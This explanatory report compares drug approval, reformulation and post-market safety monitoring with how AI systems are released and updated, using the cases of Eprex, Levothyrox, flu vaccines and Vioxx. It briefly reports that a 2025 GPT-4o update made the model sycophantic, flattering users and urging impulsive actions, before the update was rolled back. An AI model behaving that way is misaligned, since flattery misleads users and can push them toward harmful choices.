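# Drug-style approval and monitoring for AI systems that keep changing

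## How a drug is approved and how an AI system is released

A government regulator decides whether a company may sell a medicine, and for which uses. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in the United Kingdom it is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Before the first sale, the company must supply evidence of safety and benefit, much of it from trials in people. With artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as the chatbot ChatGPT, the company that builds the system usually also tests it, decides when it is ready for release and keeps changing it afterwards. During 2026 a White House adviser and a Nobel laureate each suggested that AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release, as drug companies do. Whether that would work depends partly on what happens to the product after approval.

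### The drug route

Developing a drug takes roughly ten to fourteen years. The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study that starts with tens of thousands of candidate substances, gives a timeline of three to six years before clinical trials, six to seven years for the trials and six to twelve months for the FDA's review. In the preclinical period, researchers test a substance in the laboratory and then in animals. These studies are usually small, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, but they must provide detailed information on doses and toxicity, which researchers use to decide whether to test the drug in people.

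Before the first human dose the company asks the FDA for permission. Its application contains the animal results, details of manufacture and a written plan for each proposed trial. The FDA has 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold. Three phases follow, with these typical figures from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
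|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

In phase 1, researchers look for the dose the body can tolerate and for acute side effects, often in healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they give the drug to people who have the disease. The few hundred patients in this phase are too few to show whether the drug helps, but the results add to the safety data and guide the design of the next trials. In phase 3, researchers test whether the drug has a real benefit. This phase also supplies most of the safety data, because longer and larger trials are more likely to reveal rare or delayed effects. Multiplying the pass rates for the three phases shows that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

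The sequence is a form of staged approval, in which permission widens as evidence accumulates. It is slow mainly because patients vary. They differ in age, genes, diet, other illnesses and earlier treatment, and a drug that looks good on a computer screen may miss its target or harm some of them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026).

The company then files a marketing application with everything it knows about the drug. FDA specialists review each part, inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or missing data, and the agency has 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete application, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Until recently, the FDA asked for two large controlled trials, but two of its top officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would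 normally be enough. The confirmatory evidence can include data from animal models, related drugs or patients' records. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

The regulator approves a particular formulation, meaning the active substance together with its other ingredients, dose and form. The drug comes with a label, the official text that states its uses, doses, risks and warnings. The label also tells doctors and patients how the drug works and what to do after an overdose, according to RAPS's *Prescription Drug Product Submission*, an excerpt from a book on drug regulation. The company generally needs the FDA's consent to change the formulation or to change the label, which is called relabeling.

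The search for harm continues after approval. FDA staff, in slides on drug safety, list three weaknesses of trials before approval: few patients, a narrow range of patients and a short duration. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a large phase 3 trial has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case, even if all 3,000 participants take the drug. Short trials can also miss harms with a long latency, the time between exposure to a product and the appearance of the harm it causes. For example, a one-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes five years to develop.

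Regulators therefore rely on post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of evidence of harm after a product is in use. In the United States, patients, doctors and manufacturers send reports to the FDA's MedWatch programme, and the FDA also searches large databases of health records and insurance claims through its Sentinel Initiative. Analysts look for a signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify investigating whether a product causes a harm, but not yet proof that it does. The FDA's *Step 5* states that complete safety information is impossible to have at approval and that a fuller understanding of a product's safety develops over its months and years on the market.

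### The AI route

A system like ChatGPT is built around a model, a very large mathematical function. The model's weights, which are numbers set by training, determine how it responds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes development in stages, starting with data collection. In pre-training, usually the most computationally intensive stage, developers run huge amounts of that data through the model and adjust the weights until it has picked up the patterns. In fine-tuning, they adjust an existing model's weights through further training, using smaller, selected sets of examples and feedback on its answers to make it better at its intended tasks.

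An AI system is a trained model together with its system prompt, scaffold, tools, safeguards and settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference between a model and a product with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Most products also have a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Many have a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to take repeated steps, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

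A version is an AI system in one exact configuration. Changing any part of the system creates a new version, even if the name users see stays the same. Companies use the word more loosely in their marketing, but the stricter sense matters for safety evidence because a test covers only the configuration that was tested.

Before release, companies run the model on prepared questions, have people try it out, and sometimes give it to a fraction of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, also tests some models. By May 2026 it had carried out 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had agreements with five large developers, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). Such reviews are short by the standards of medicine. Demis Hassabis, the head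 of Google DeepMind, has proposed that companies share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Marcus welcomes the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*.

Release can be gradual. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, and gave access to a small group of partner companies. As in a drug trial, few were exposed at first, but Anthropic itself decided who came next and when. Companies also choose whether to keep a model's weights on their own computers or publish them for download. A company that keeps the weights can change the version for all its users at once, while a downloaded copy stays the same until its holder changes it.

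Developers keep updating AI systems after release, and the changes can come within days of each other. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Tests on prepared questions had missed the problem. Some human testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users in a trial had reacted favourably, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the case. OpenAI began to restore an earlier version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's remedies included changes to both training and system prompts.

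The version lifetime is the time from a version's release until its maker changes or withdraws it. For the April update, it was three days, counting to the start of the rollback. A bad update is an extreme case, but GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch, as Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted from OpenAI's account.

### Two claims about the difference

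On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on television that the government was studying an order under which powerful new models could be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Mythos had prompted the proposal, and his concern was computer security. The executive order of June 2026 was less strict and expressly prohibits a licensing scheme. RealClearMarkets' *A Safety Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) noted the prohibition with approval.

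Two days after Hassett's interview, Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026). He argues that a drug's chemical properties are fixed, so its risks are "bounded and measurable", however complex. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters (in essence, its weights) and a nearly infinite range of things that users might type. A regulator can estimate probabilities for a drug, but Lyons thinks a model presents unforeseen dangers that nobody can quantify. He points out that developers with full access to their own models still cannot stop them from stating falsehoods, and concludes that a government certificate would give a false sense of security.

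This argument conflates two independent claims, that a product changes over time and that its behaviour is hard to bound. The word "fixed" suggests the first, but nearly all of Lyons's reasoning concerns the second. A model that someone downloads and never alters is as fixed as a tablet, yet people can still ask it an endless variety of questions, so everything Lyons says about uncertainty applies to it. A program that only looks for tumours in one type of scan has a narrow task, and testers can check it against scans with known answers, but its maker may retrain it every month.

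Because a drug's chemistry is fixed, evidence about it can add up while patients go on taking the same thing. Its risks are still not fully known on the day of approval, as the FDA concedes. AI systems may be hard to regulate because their behaviour is hard to bound or because they keep changing, and these problems call for different remedies. For the first, regulators might demand broader tests or restrict what people may use the product for. For the second, they need a rule about which changes require fresh evidence. Whether drug-style approval can keep pace with AI depends on the second problem, which would remain even if a single version could be tested perfectly.

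Lawrence Tallon, the chief executive of the MHRA, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 30 June 2026 that medical regulators have assumed a small-molecule medicine is "essentially a static product", which does the same thing after licensing as before it. "AI does not do that", he said (transcript, *Innovation in the NHS*, 2026). Asked whether medical software really evolves by itself, he answered yes. He was discussing software for diagnosis and treatment, so his remarks may not apply to general chatbots.

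Tallon takes this as a reason to rebuild approval, whereas Lyons takes the difficulty he raises as a reason to do without it. Tallon expects regulators to keep a check before sale but to put much more weight on post-market surveillance, because software, unlike a pill, can send back data in real time. He also relies on what US device law calls a predetermined change control plan, which is approved in advance and sets out the changes a maker may make without a new review. If the software moves outside the agreed limits, the maker has to go back to the regulator.

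In October, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, said on a podcast that AI companies should have to satisfy a regulator before release, though he did not call for a halt. He said drug makers must convince the FDA, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and he thought AI should face at least such a requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). In the fuller account in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he wants to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show why a system is safe enough, so that the public no longer has to discover where it is dangerous.

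*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, which opposes the idea, objects that a typical drug needs 10 to 15 years, while AI models "come and go in just 10-15 months". This counts against copying the drug timetable but much less against a 30-day review, and Hinton's case for shifting the burden of proof does not depend on how long the proof takes. The harder problem for both Hassett and Hinton is that "before release" is a single moment for a drug but recurs with every update to an AI system.

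A tablet sold ten years after approval normally has the formulation that patients took in the trials, or one close enough for the trial results to still apply. Evidence from the trials, the first reports of side effects and the latest study of health records can therefore be combined, because it all concerns essentially the same product. The FDA relies on this consistency when it approves generic drugs, the copies that other firms may sell once a patent has expired. Their makers show that the copy is equivalent in the body and need not repeat the clinical trials.

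Evidence about an AI system accumulates less neatly than evidence about a drug, because the system can change while keeping the same name. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the name had covered at least six versions, and more if OpenAI also changed the system prompt between updates. A complaint from the last weekend of April described a version that OpenAI was withdrawing by the following Monday. As OpenAI restored an earlier version, tests of that version became relevant again, and tests of the withdrawn one would soon no longer apply to what people were using.

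## How far an approved drug's formulation stays fixed

Companies alter approved drugs too. They replace ingredients, move factories and change packaging, sometimes 30 years after the first sale. How much new evidence they need depends on what the regulator originally approved.

### What approval pins down

US federal regulations require a company applying to sell a drug to describe how it makes and purifies the active substance, what else goes into the product, and how it manufactures and packages the product (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). The company must also supply a specification, which is a list of tests with the limits each batch has to meet, for example on strength and purity. To support the expiry date, it must provide data on how long the product stays within those limits.

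An approved formulation is fixed only within limits. Levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone, breaks down when exposed to light, oxygen or humidity, according to *Advancing drug safety and mitigating health concerns*, a laboratory study of the drug. A tablet near its expiry date can therefore contain less of the hormone than a newly made one.

The FDA (2004) adopted the present scheme for later changes after proposing it in 1999. The current text, in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, obliges a company to tell the FDA about every change beyond the variations that the approval already allows. The procedure depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency:

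| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Wait for the FDA's approval | Replacing an inactive ingredient; a new synthesis that may alter the impurities |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA and wait at least 30 days | Equipment of a different design for a protein drug, if the process stays the same |
| Moderate, in categories that the FDA has singled out | Notify the FDA and start at once | An additional quality test; a new bottle size for a syrup |
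| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Removing a colouring; a later expiry date backed by full shelf-life data |

The FDA can halt a 30-day change if it decides that the change needs prior approval or that information is missing. Certain added warnings are among the changes that can start at once. For several related changes, the FDA guidance *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004) recommends following the strictest procedure that applies to any of them.

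A company can also agree with the FDA in advance on how it will test a manufacturing change. It submits a protocol that names the type of change, the studies it will run and the results it must obtain. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company may later be able to report such a change under a lighter procedure. Change plans for medical AI use the same idea.

### How bioequivalence works

A new inactive ingredient can alter how fast a tablet dissolves and how much of the drug reaches the blood. Repeating the phase 3 trials would take years, so the company usually compares the new product with the old one in a bioequivalence study:

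1. Healthy volunteers, often a few dozen, take a dose of one product and later, once it has cleared from the body, a dose of the other. Half of them start with the new product and half with the old.
2. Researchers take blood samples over hours or days and plot the drug's concentration against time. The area under the curve measures total exposure, and the top of the curve gives the peak concentration.
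3. For both measures, they divide each volunteer's result on the new product by the same person's result on the old one. They average these ratios on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out.
4. They calculate a 90% confidence interval around the average ratio. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 90% of such intervals would contain the true average.
5. The new product passes if the whole interval lies between 80% and 125%.

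The upper limit is 125% (1 divided by 0.80) so that the test gives the same result whichever product is the numerator. In practice, a copy with an average ratio of 80% would fail because part of its interval would lie below the lower limit. People sometimes misread the rule as allowing a copy to be 20% weaker.

For a trial of this design, the interval is approximately

R × exp(± t × s × √(2/n))

where R is the average ratio, n is the number of volunteers and s measures how much one person's exposure varies from dose to dose. The multiplier t is about 1.65 in a large trial. With 24 volunteers and s at 0.234, two identical products would typically give an interval of about 89% to 112%. That passes the ordinary limits. It would fail the narrower limits of 90% to 111% that European regulators apply to levothyroxine, because small differences in dose matter for this drug, as Concordet, Gandia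 and colleagues (2019) explain in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*. Meeting the narrower limits takes a larger trial.

The test relies on the inference that if the same substance reaches the blood in the same amounts and at the same speed, it should have the same effects, so the original trials still apply. This inference is strong for most small molecules, and AI developers have no equally short test for a changed system. But a bioequivalence study ends within days or weeks and measures averages in healthy people. Two reformulations show how each limit can matter.

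### Eprex and its new stabiliser

Eprex is a brand of epoetin, an artificial form of erythropoietin, the hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States, and many of its users had kidney disease. Until 1998 it contained albumin, a protein from human blood that kept the epoetin stable. The worry was that the albumin might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, according to the case report *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation*. In 1998 the company replaced the albumin with glycine and polysorbate 80, a detergent-like additive, in most countries where it sold Eprex.

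Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia, in which the bone marrow almost stops making red cells. Their immune systems had produced antibodies against the injected epoetin, and these also blocked the patients' own erythropoietin. Bennett, Luminari and colleagues (2004), in *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy*, found reports of three such patients on any epoetin between 1988 and 1998, and of 175 on Eprex alone from January 1998 to April 2004.

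Boven, Stryker and colleagues (2005), in *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, counted 206 Eprex cases among kidney patients up to June 2004. Where the route was known, every patient had received at least some injections under the skin. The authors sorted the cases by the form of Eprex and divided them by patient-years, where one patient-year is one person treated for a year:

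| Form injected under the skin | Cases | Patient-years | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With albumin | 10 | 598,690 | 0.17 |
| Polysorbate 80, syringe with uncoated rubber stopper | 182 | 530,991 | 3.43 |
| Polysorbate 80, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 43,659 | 0.23 |
| Polysorbate 80, vial | 1 | 71,630 | 0.14 |

One explanation is that the harm came from the syringes' uncoated rubber stoppers. Chemical analysis showed that polysorbate 80 drew compounds out of the rubber, and in mice these compounds strengthened the immune response to a test protein. Syringes with rubber stoppers had been in use since 1994, apparently without trouble. If this explanation is right, changing one ingredient in the drug made the existing stoppers dangerous.

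The other main explanation is that epoetin molecules clumped together. *Impact of Aggregation on the Immunogenicity of Therapeutic Recombinant Biological Products* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that the new formulation was less stable and so more prone to clumping, which can provoke antibodies. A trial of another epoetin, HX575, makes this plausible. Researchers stopped the trial after two patients developed antibodies, and then found unusually high levels of clumped protein in a few syringes. They suspected that tungsten from the pins used to shape the glass had caused the clumping, according to *Evaluation of the safety and immunogenicity of subcutaneous HX575 epoetin alfa*.

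The figures for vials favour the stopper explanation. At the rate seen with uncoated syringes, there would have been about 25 cases among patients using polysorbate vials, but only one occurred. Clumping caused by the formulation alone should have affected the vials too. However, Boven and colleagues had to assume that the patient had used a syringe in 46 of the 182 uncoated-syringe cases, based on what was sold in the patient's country, and Johnson & Johnson funded the study. Chen and colleagues add that other changes in formulation, manufacturing and batches coincided with the outbreak, so the timing cannot establish the cause.

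The recovery does not identify the cause either, because several remedies were introduced close together. European authorities ruled out injecting the drug under the skin for kidney patients in December 2002, the company improved cold storage, and coated stoppers replaced the uncoated ones in April 2003. Bennett and colleagues reported an 83% fall in incidence after changes to storage, handling and administration.

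A comparison of blood levels would have been little use against this harm. On average, doctors diagnosed the condition nine months after a patient's first dose, and even the worst form had only about one case per 2,900 patient-years. Investigators found the pattern because hundreds of thousands of people had used each main form for long enough to compare them. The European restriction still came more than four years after the change of stabiliser.

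### Levothyrox and the complaints after a passed test

About 2.6 million people in France took Levothyrox, a levothyroxine tablet made by the German company Merck. The French medicines regulator, ANSM (2017), had asked Merck to keep the amount of hormone more stable through the tablet's shelf life. In March 2017 Merck introduced a version that kept the same hormone but replaced the lactose with mannitol and citric acid. The old version left the market, so patients had little choice but to switch.

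The new tablet had passed a bioequivalence trial in 204 volunteers, far more than usual. Its average total exposure was 99.3% of the old tablet's, with a 90% confidence interval of 95.6% to 103.2%, well within the narrow limits. Yet by 17 April 2018, 31,411 patients had reported side effects after switching, which Concordet and colleagues put at 1.43% of those who had changed tablets.

They suspect that the average hid differences between individuals. When they reanalysed the trial data, the ratio between absorption from the two tablets fell outside 90% to 111% for 67% of the volunteers. If some people absorb more from the new tablet and others less, the differences cancel out in the average, but each person still gets a different dose than before. They also point out that a bioequivalence trial is not meant to show that every patient can switch safely.

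Day-to-day variation in how much of the drug each person absorbs could explain the 67%. In *Comment on*, a letter replying to the article, Lechat, Ropers and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials in which no one responded differently to the two formulations. Nearly every simulated trial had at least as many ratios outside the limits as the real one. By the formula above, with s at 0.234, about three-quarters of individual ratios would fall outside 90% to 111% even if the tablets were identical. To separate lasting personal differences from daily variation, researchers would have to give each person each product more than once. Concordet and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was not designed for this, and regulators have considered requiring repeated dosing but never adopted the requirement.

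Lechat and colleagues propose a simpler physical cause. Old tablets could leave the factory with up to 110% of the stated dose, to allow for decay, but new ones had to stay between 95% and 105%. Depending on the age of the old tablets, a patient's daily dose could have changed by as much as 10% with the switch, enough to make people who are very sensitive to it unwell. On this account, patients felt the effects of a change that made the product more consistent.

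Many of the complaints may instead reflect a nocebo effect, in which people develop symptoms, or blame a medicine for symptoms they already had, because they expect harm. New Zealand had a similar episode in 2007 and 2008, after the maker of Eltroxin, another thyroxine tablet, moved production from Canada to Germany. The hormone was unchanged, but the tablets looked and tasted different. Reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, according to *The Nocebo Effect*, a review article. The US rules sort changes by their likely effect on the drug's quality and count removing a colouring as minor, though patients may notice such a change more than one that matters chemically.

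Several findings from France fit this explanation. Mass reporting began in August 2017, months after many patients had switched, although their symptoms may have started earlier. Doctors check the dose with a blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone, and ANSM found normal results in two-thirds of the patients whose complaints it analysed. It also found no new kind of side effect. *Consequences of switching to the new Levothyrox formula in France* (2019), a study of national health-insurance records by the public research group EPI-PHARE, found no increase in deaths, hospital stays or sick leave of a week or more. Outpatient visits did rise between August and October 2017, and patients used more tranquillisers. EPI-PHARE attributed the results to the difficulties of switching, including poor information for patients, and found no sign that the new tablet was toxic.

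The nocebo effect cannot easily explain abnormal blood tests. Among 1,745 patients with test results from before and after the switch, 23% had too little thyroid activity afterwards and 10% had too much. Nobody can tell how many of these cases the switch caused without the same figures for patients who did not complain. A real change in dose probably affected a minority, while publicity and expectation better explain why so many patients complained. Serious reports later fell by 90%, according to ANSM's *Médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2020).

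### Influenza vaccines and yearly strain changes

Influenza vaccine makers change the active ingredient itself, often every year, because the virus mutates and antibodies against last winter's strains may protect poorly against the next winter's. The World Health Organization recommends strains each February for the coming northern winter and each September for the southern one. The FDA must approve the updated vaccine before sale, but it does not ask for a new efficacy trial comparing illness rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

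There is no time to run an efficacy trial each time the strains in the flu vaccine change. Vaccination starts about six months after the new strains are recommended, and a trial would need a whole winter, by which time the virus might have changed again. Regulators can accept a new strain without an efficacy trial because they hold almost everything else constant. The manufacturer uses the same process as before, and a standard injection contains 15 micrograms of haemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the virus, from each strain. A laboratory test checks that amount. Earlier research has linked antibodies against haemagglutinin to protection, so there is good reason to expect a new strain prepared the same way to work the same way.

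The flu vaccine's effectiveness still varies from year to year. Researchers estimate it each winter by comparing vaccination rates among patients who test positive and negative for influenza. US estimates ranged from about 60% in 2010–11 to 19% in 2014–15, when the main circulating strain had drifted from the one in the vaccine.

The European Union used to require a small trial of influenza vaccines every year, in about 50 younger and 50 older adults, to check antibodies and common side effects. It dropped the requirement in the mid-2010s and asked manufacturers for closer safety surveillance at the start of each season. Such surveillance works well when a harm appears quickly. In 2010 the Australian company CSL put new strains through its existing process, and the resulting vaccine caused fevers and convulsions in young children far more often than earlier ones had. The convulsions usually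 came within a day of the injection, so doctors could connect them to the vaccine. Australia suspended influenza vaccination for that age group in April, within weeks of the season's start. CSL later attributed the reactions to the process, which had not broken up the new strains thoroughly enough, so keeping the process unchanged had not ensured consistent results.

### How fixed is fixed enough

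Lyons's description of a drug's chemistry as fixed is therefore too strong for the whole product, but products stay stable enough for evidence to accumulate. Eprex had been in use for about nine years when its stabiliser changed, and Levothyrox for some 30 years before its reformulation. Influenza vaccines change much more often, but in a part that regulators have chosen beforehand. In all these cases investigators knew what the main change was and when it happened, and had years of experience with the earlier product for comparison. A short test usually spares the company a new set of clinical trials, but it can miss a harm such as the Eprex antibodies, which were discovered only because the new formulation stayed in use for years.

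## How long a drug's label takes to reflect new risks

A drug's formulation may stay nearly the same for decades while companies and regulators add warnings to its label about harms that the trials missed. It can take years for someone to notice a harm and connect it with the drug, and then years more for the regulator and the company to agree on new wording.

### From an injured patient to a signal

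The process often begins when a doctor or patient suspects that a drug has caused an illness and reports it. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected case must report it to the FDA within 15 days. On 11 March 2026 the FDA opened a public website, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, where anyone can search these reports in near real time. Researchers previously had to download and process quarterly files. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System*, found 32.8 million reports there on the first day, including about 2.1 million from 2025.

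Even with faster access to the reports, analysts cannot calculate from them how often a drug causes harm, because the reports do not include how many people took it. A hundred reports of liver failure would be alarming for a drug with 10,000 users but might be unremarkable for one with 10 million. The arthritis drug Humira has more than 660,000 reports, partly because so many people have used it for so long.

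Over 90% of serious drug reactions also never reach a reporting system, according to an estimate cited in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), so 100 reports would represent more than 1,000 cases. The share reported also changes, because news coverage, official warnings and lawsuits prompt more reports. Many reports lack basic details such as the patient's age, which was missing from 38.5% of those Lakhan counted.

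Analysts partly get round the missing number of users by comparing reports with one another. A common measure is

[a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

where a is the number of reports that link the drug to a particular harm, b is the number of other reports about the drug, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If liver failure makes up 5% of the reports on one drug and 1% of the reports on the rest, the ratio is 5, and analysts have a reason to read the individual cases. But a ratio of this kind depends on people's reporting habits as much as on the drug, according to the editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*. One remedy is to repeat the analysis on reports from Japan, Europe or the World Health Organization.

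A drug is much easier to link to a rare illness than to a common one. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* accepts even a single well-documented case as a possible signal, particularly if the illness hardly ever occurs without the drug or comes back when the patient takes the drug again. Pure red cell aplasia, the condition linked to Eprex, was rare enough to stand out. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor treating one in a 70-year-old with arthritis may never suspect the painkiller. The link is even harder to spot when the illness appears long after treatment begins. In reports of cancer among people taking conventional arthritis drugs, the median time from starting treatment to the cancer ranged from 3.6 to 7.1 years, depending on the drug.

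### From a signal to a new warning

FDA staff screen incoming reports on certain new drugs every week for three years after approval, according to Citeline's *Postmarketing Safety*. Once they have a signal, they follow a procedure with time limits, set out in the agency's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020). If the FDA then decides that the label needs a new warning about a serious risk, it writes to the company, according to its draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025).

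| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| FDA staff decide whether the signal deserves a full evaluation | About 45 days |
| A team examines reports, trials and published research, and the FDA makes a decision | 6 months for a risk that could affect public health or the balance of benefit and risk; 12 months for others |
| The company submits new wording or explains why it objects | 30 days |

If everyone keeps to these limits, the company replies 8 to 15 months after the signal. The FDA can add up to six months to the evaluation while it waits for information or outside advice. It sets a separate timetable for emergencies.

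The FDA seems to meet most of these deadlines. In *Assessment of Systems and Processes to Support Evaluation of Postmarket Safety Signals* (2022), the consultancy Eastern Research Group examined the procedure's first year at the FDA's main drug centre. It found that most signals met the 45-day limit and most evaluations finished on time. However, some staff delayed opening an official record to allow more time for the preliminary work, so the recorded times are sometimes shorter than the actual times.

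The public can learn of a signal before the FDA reaches a decision. Every quarter the agency publishes a list of signals from its reporting system that have entered full evaluation. Under an FDA procedure revised in December 2025, each list appears about 90 days after the quarter ends, so a signal that enters evaluation at the start of a quarter becomes public about six months later.

Under the rules in the eCFR, a company can add or strengthen a warning on a drug's label as soon as the FDA receives its application for the change, and the agency reviews the wording afterwards. The company must have newly acquired information and enough evidence that the drug causes the harm, a condition that the FDA spelled out in the Federal Register (2008). It generally needs prior approval to change the summary at the top of the label. Makers of generic drugs must normally keep the same label as the original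 drug, so they cannot change a warning before the FDA reviews it.

Until 2007, the FDA could negotiate over a warning but could not order one. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, passed that year, gave it that power and set timelines for the negotiations. Changing a label still takes time after the agency decides a change is needed. On 31 July 2025, the FDA issued a public safety communication about long-term opioid use, drawing on observational studies. The labels changed on 22 December, nearly five months later, according to the FDA's *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence*.

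### How late the warnings come

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues measured the whole delay from approval to the first major safety action. They followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 183 were conventional pharmaceuticals and 39 were biologics, which are medicines made by or from living things. They counted three kinds of safety event: withdrawals for safety reasons, FDA safety communications, and new boxed warnings, which are the most prominent warnings on a US drug label.

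The study includes 123 safety events after approval: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. They affected 71 drugs, or 32% of those studied. For those drugs, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and half came between 2.5 and 6.0 years. The study leaves out ordinary label changes, so it understates how often companies and regulators revise labels. It also cannot separate the time it took to discover a harm from the time the FDA took to act on it.

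Trials before approval can miss risks because most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's account of the research. Downing and colleagues found safety events at 2.2 times the usual rate among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence of benefit. The rate was 1.9 times as high for biologics and for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline, and 3.8 times as high for psychiatric drugs. About 60% of psychiatric drugs had a safety event, compared with 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases, according to Fricker, a medical reporter. A high rate may mean that a drug is more dangerous, that more people use it, or that regulators watch it more closely.

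A larger study suggests that some warnings have since come sooner. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) looked at 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and found that 130 (23.2%) had at least one major safety action by the end of 2024. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years before the 2007 law took effect to 1.8 years afterwards. Across all the drugs, though, there was no statistically significant difference in the time to a first action.

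AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* suggests that the new power to order warnings could explain the faster early actions. But the study did not test cause and effect, and other things changed over the same years. It also found that drugs for rare diseases, which have fewer patients in whom a harm could appear, took much longer to reach a first action.

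In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) tracked safety signals rather than drug approvals, following 603 signals that the FDA had made public from its reporting system between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 319 of those (77%) had led to a label change. Of 399 signals that were at least three years old, 27 were still open.

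In the year that Eastern Research Group studied, FDA staff closed most signals at the first stage, and signals closed there normally stay off the public list. The figures above therefore do not mean that three-quarters of all suspicions prove right.

The evidence behind the label changes is harder to judge. For 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, Dhodapkar and colleagues found 1,712 relevant publications, but 70% described single patients or small groups. The FDA had resolved 76 of the signals, and 57 of those had relevant published research, but only 17 of the 57 had at least one study that supported the FDA's decision. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative had public assessments for just four signals, and none of the assessments supported the agency's action. Dhodapkar and colleagues conclude that either the FDA relies on evidence it does not publish or it needs to investigate more thoroughly. A warning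 based on weak evidence may still be reasonable if it has few downsides and the possible harm is serious, but it can also put patients off a useful drug.

### Rofecoxib from approval to withdrawal

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis that was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Its maker was the American company Merck, which is separate from the German Merck that makes Levothyrox. Evidence of a heart risk reached the FDA early, but the label changed almost two years later:

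| Date | Event | Months after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 1999 | The FDA approves rofecoxib | 0 |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives trial results showing more heart attacks | 13 |
| April 2002 | The label gains a warning about heart attacks and strokes | 35 |
| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws the drug | 64 |

The trial results of June 2000 came from VIGOR, a Merck study of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took rofecoxib and half took naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel problems, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review article. But about 0.5% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group, as Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) recount in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

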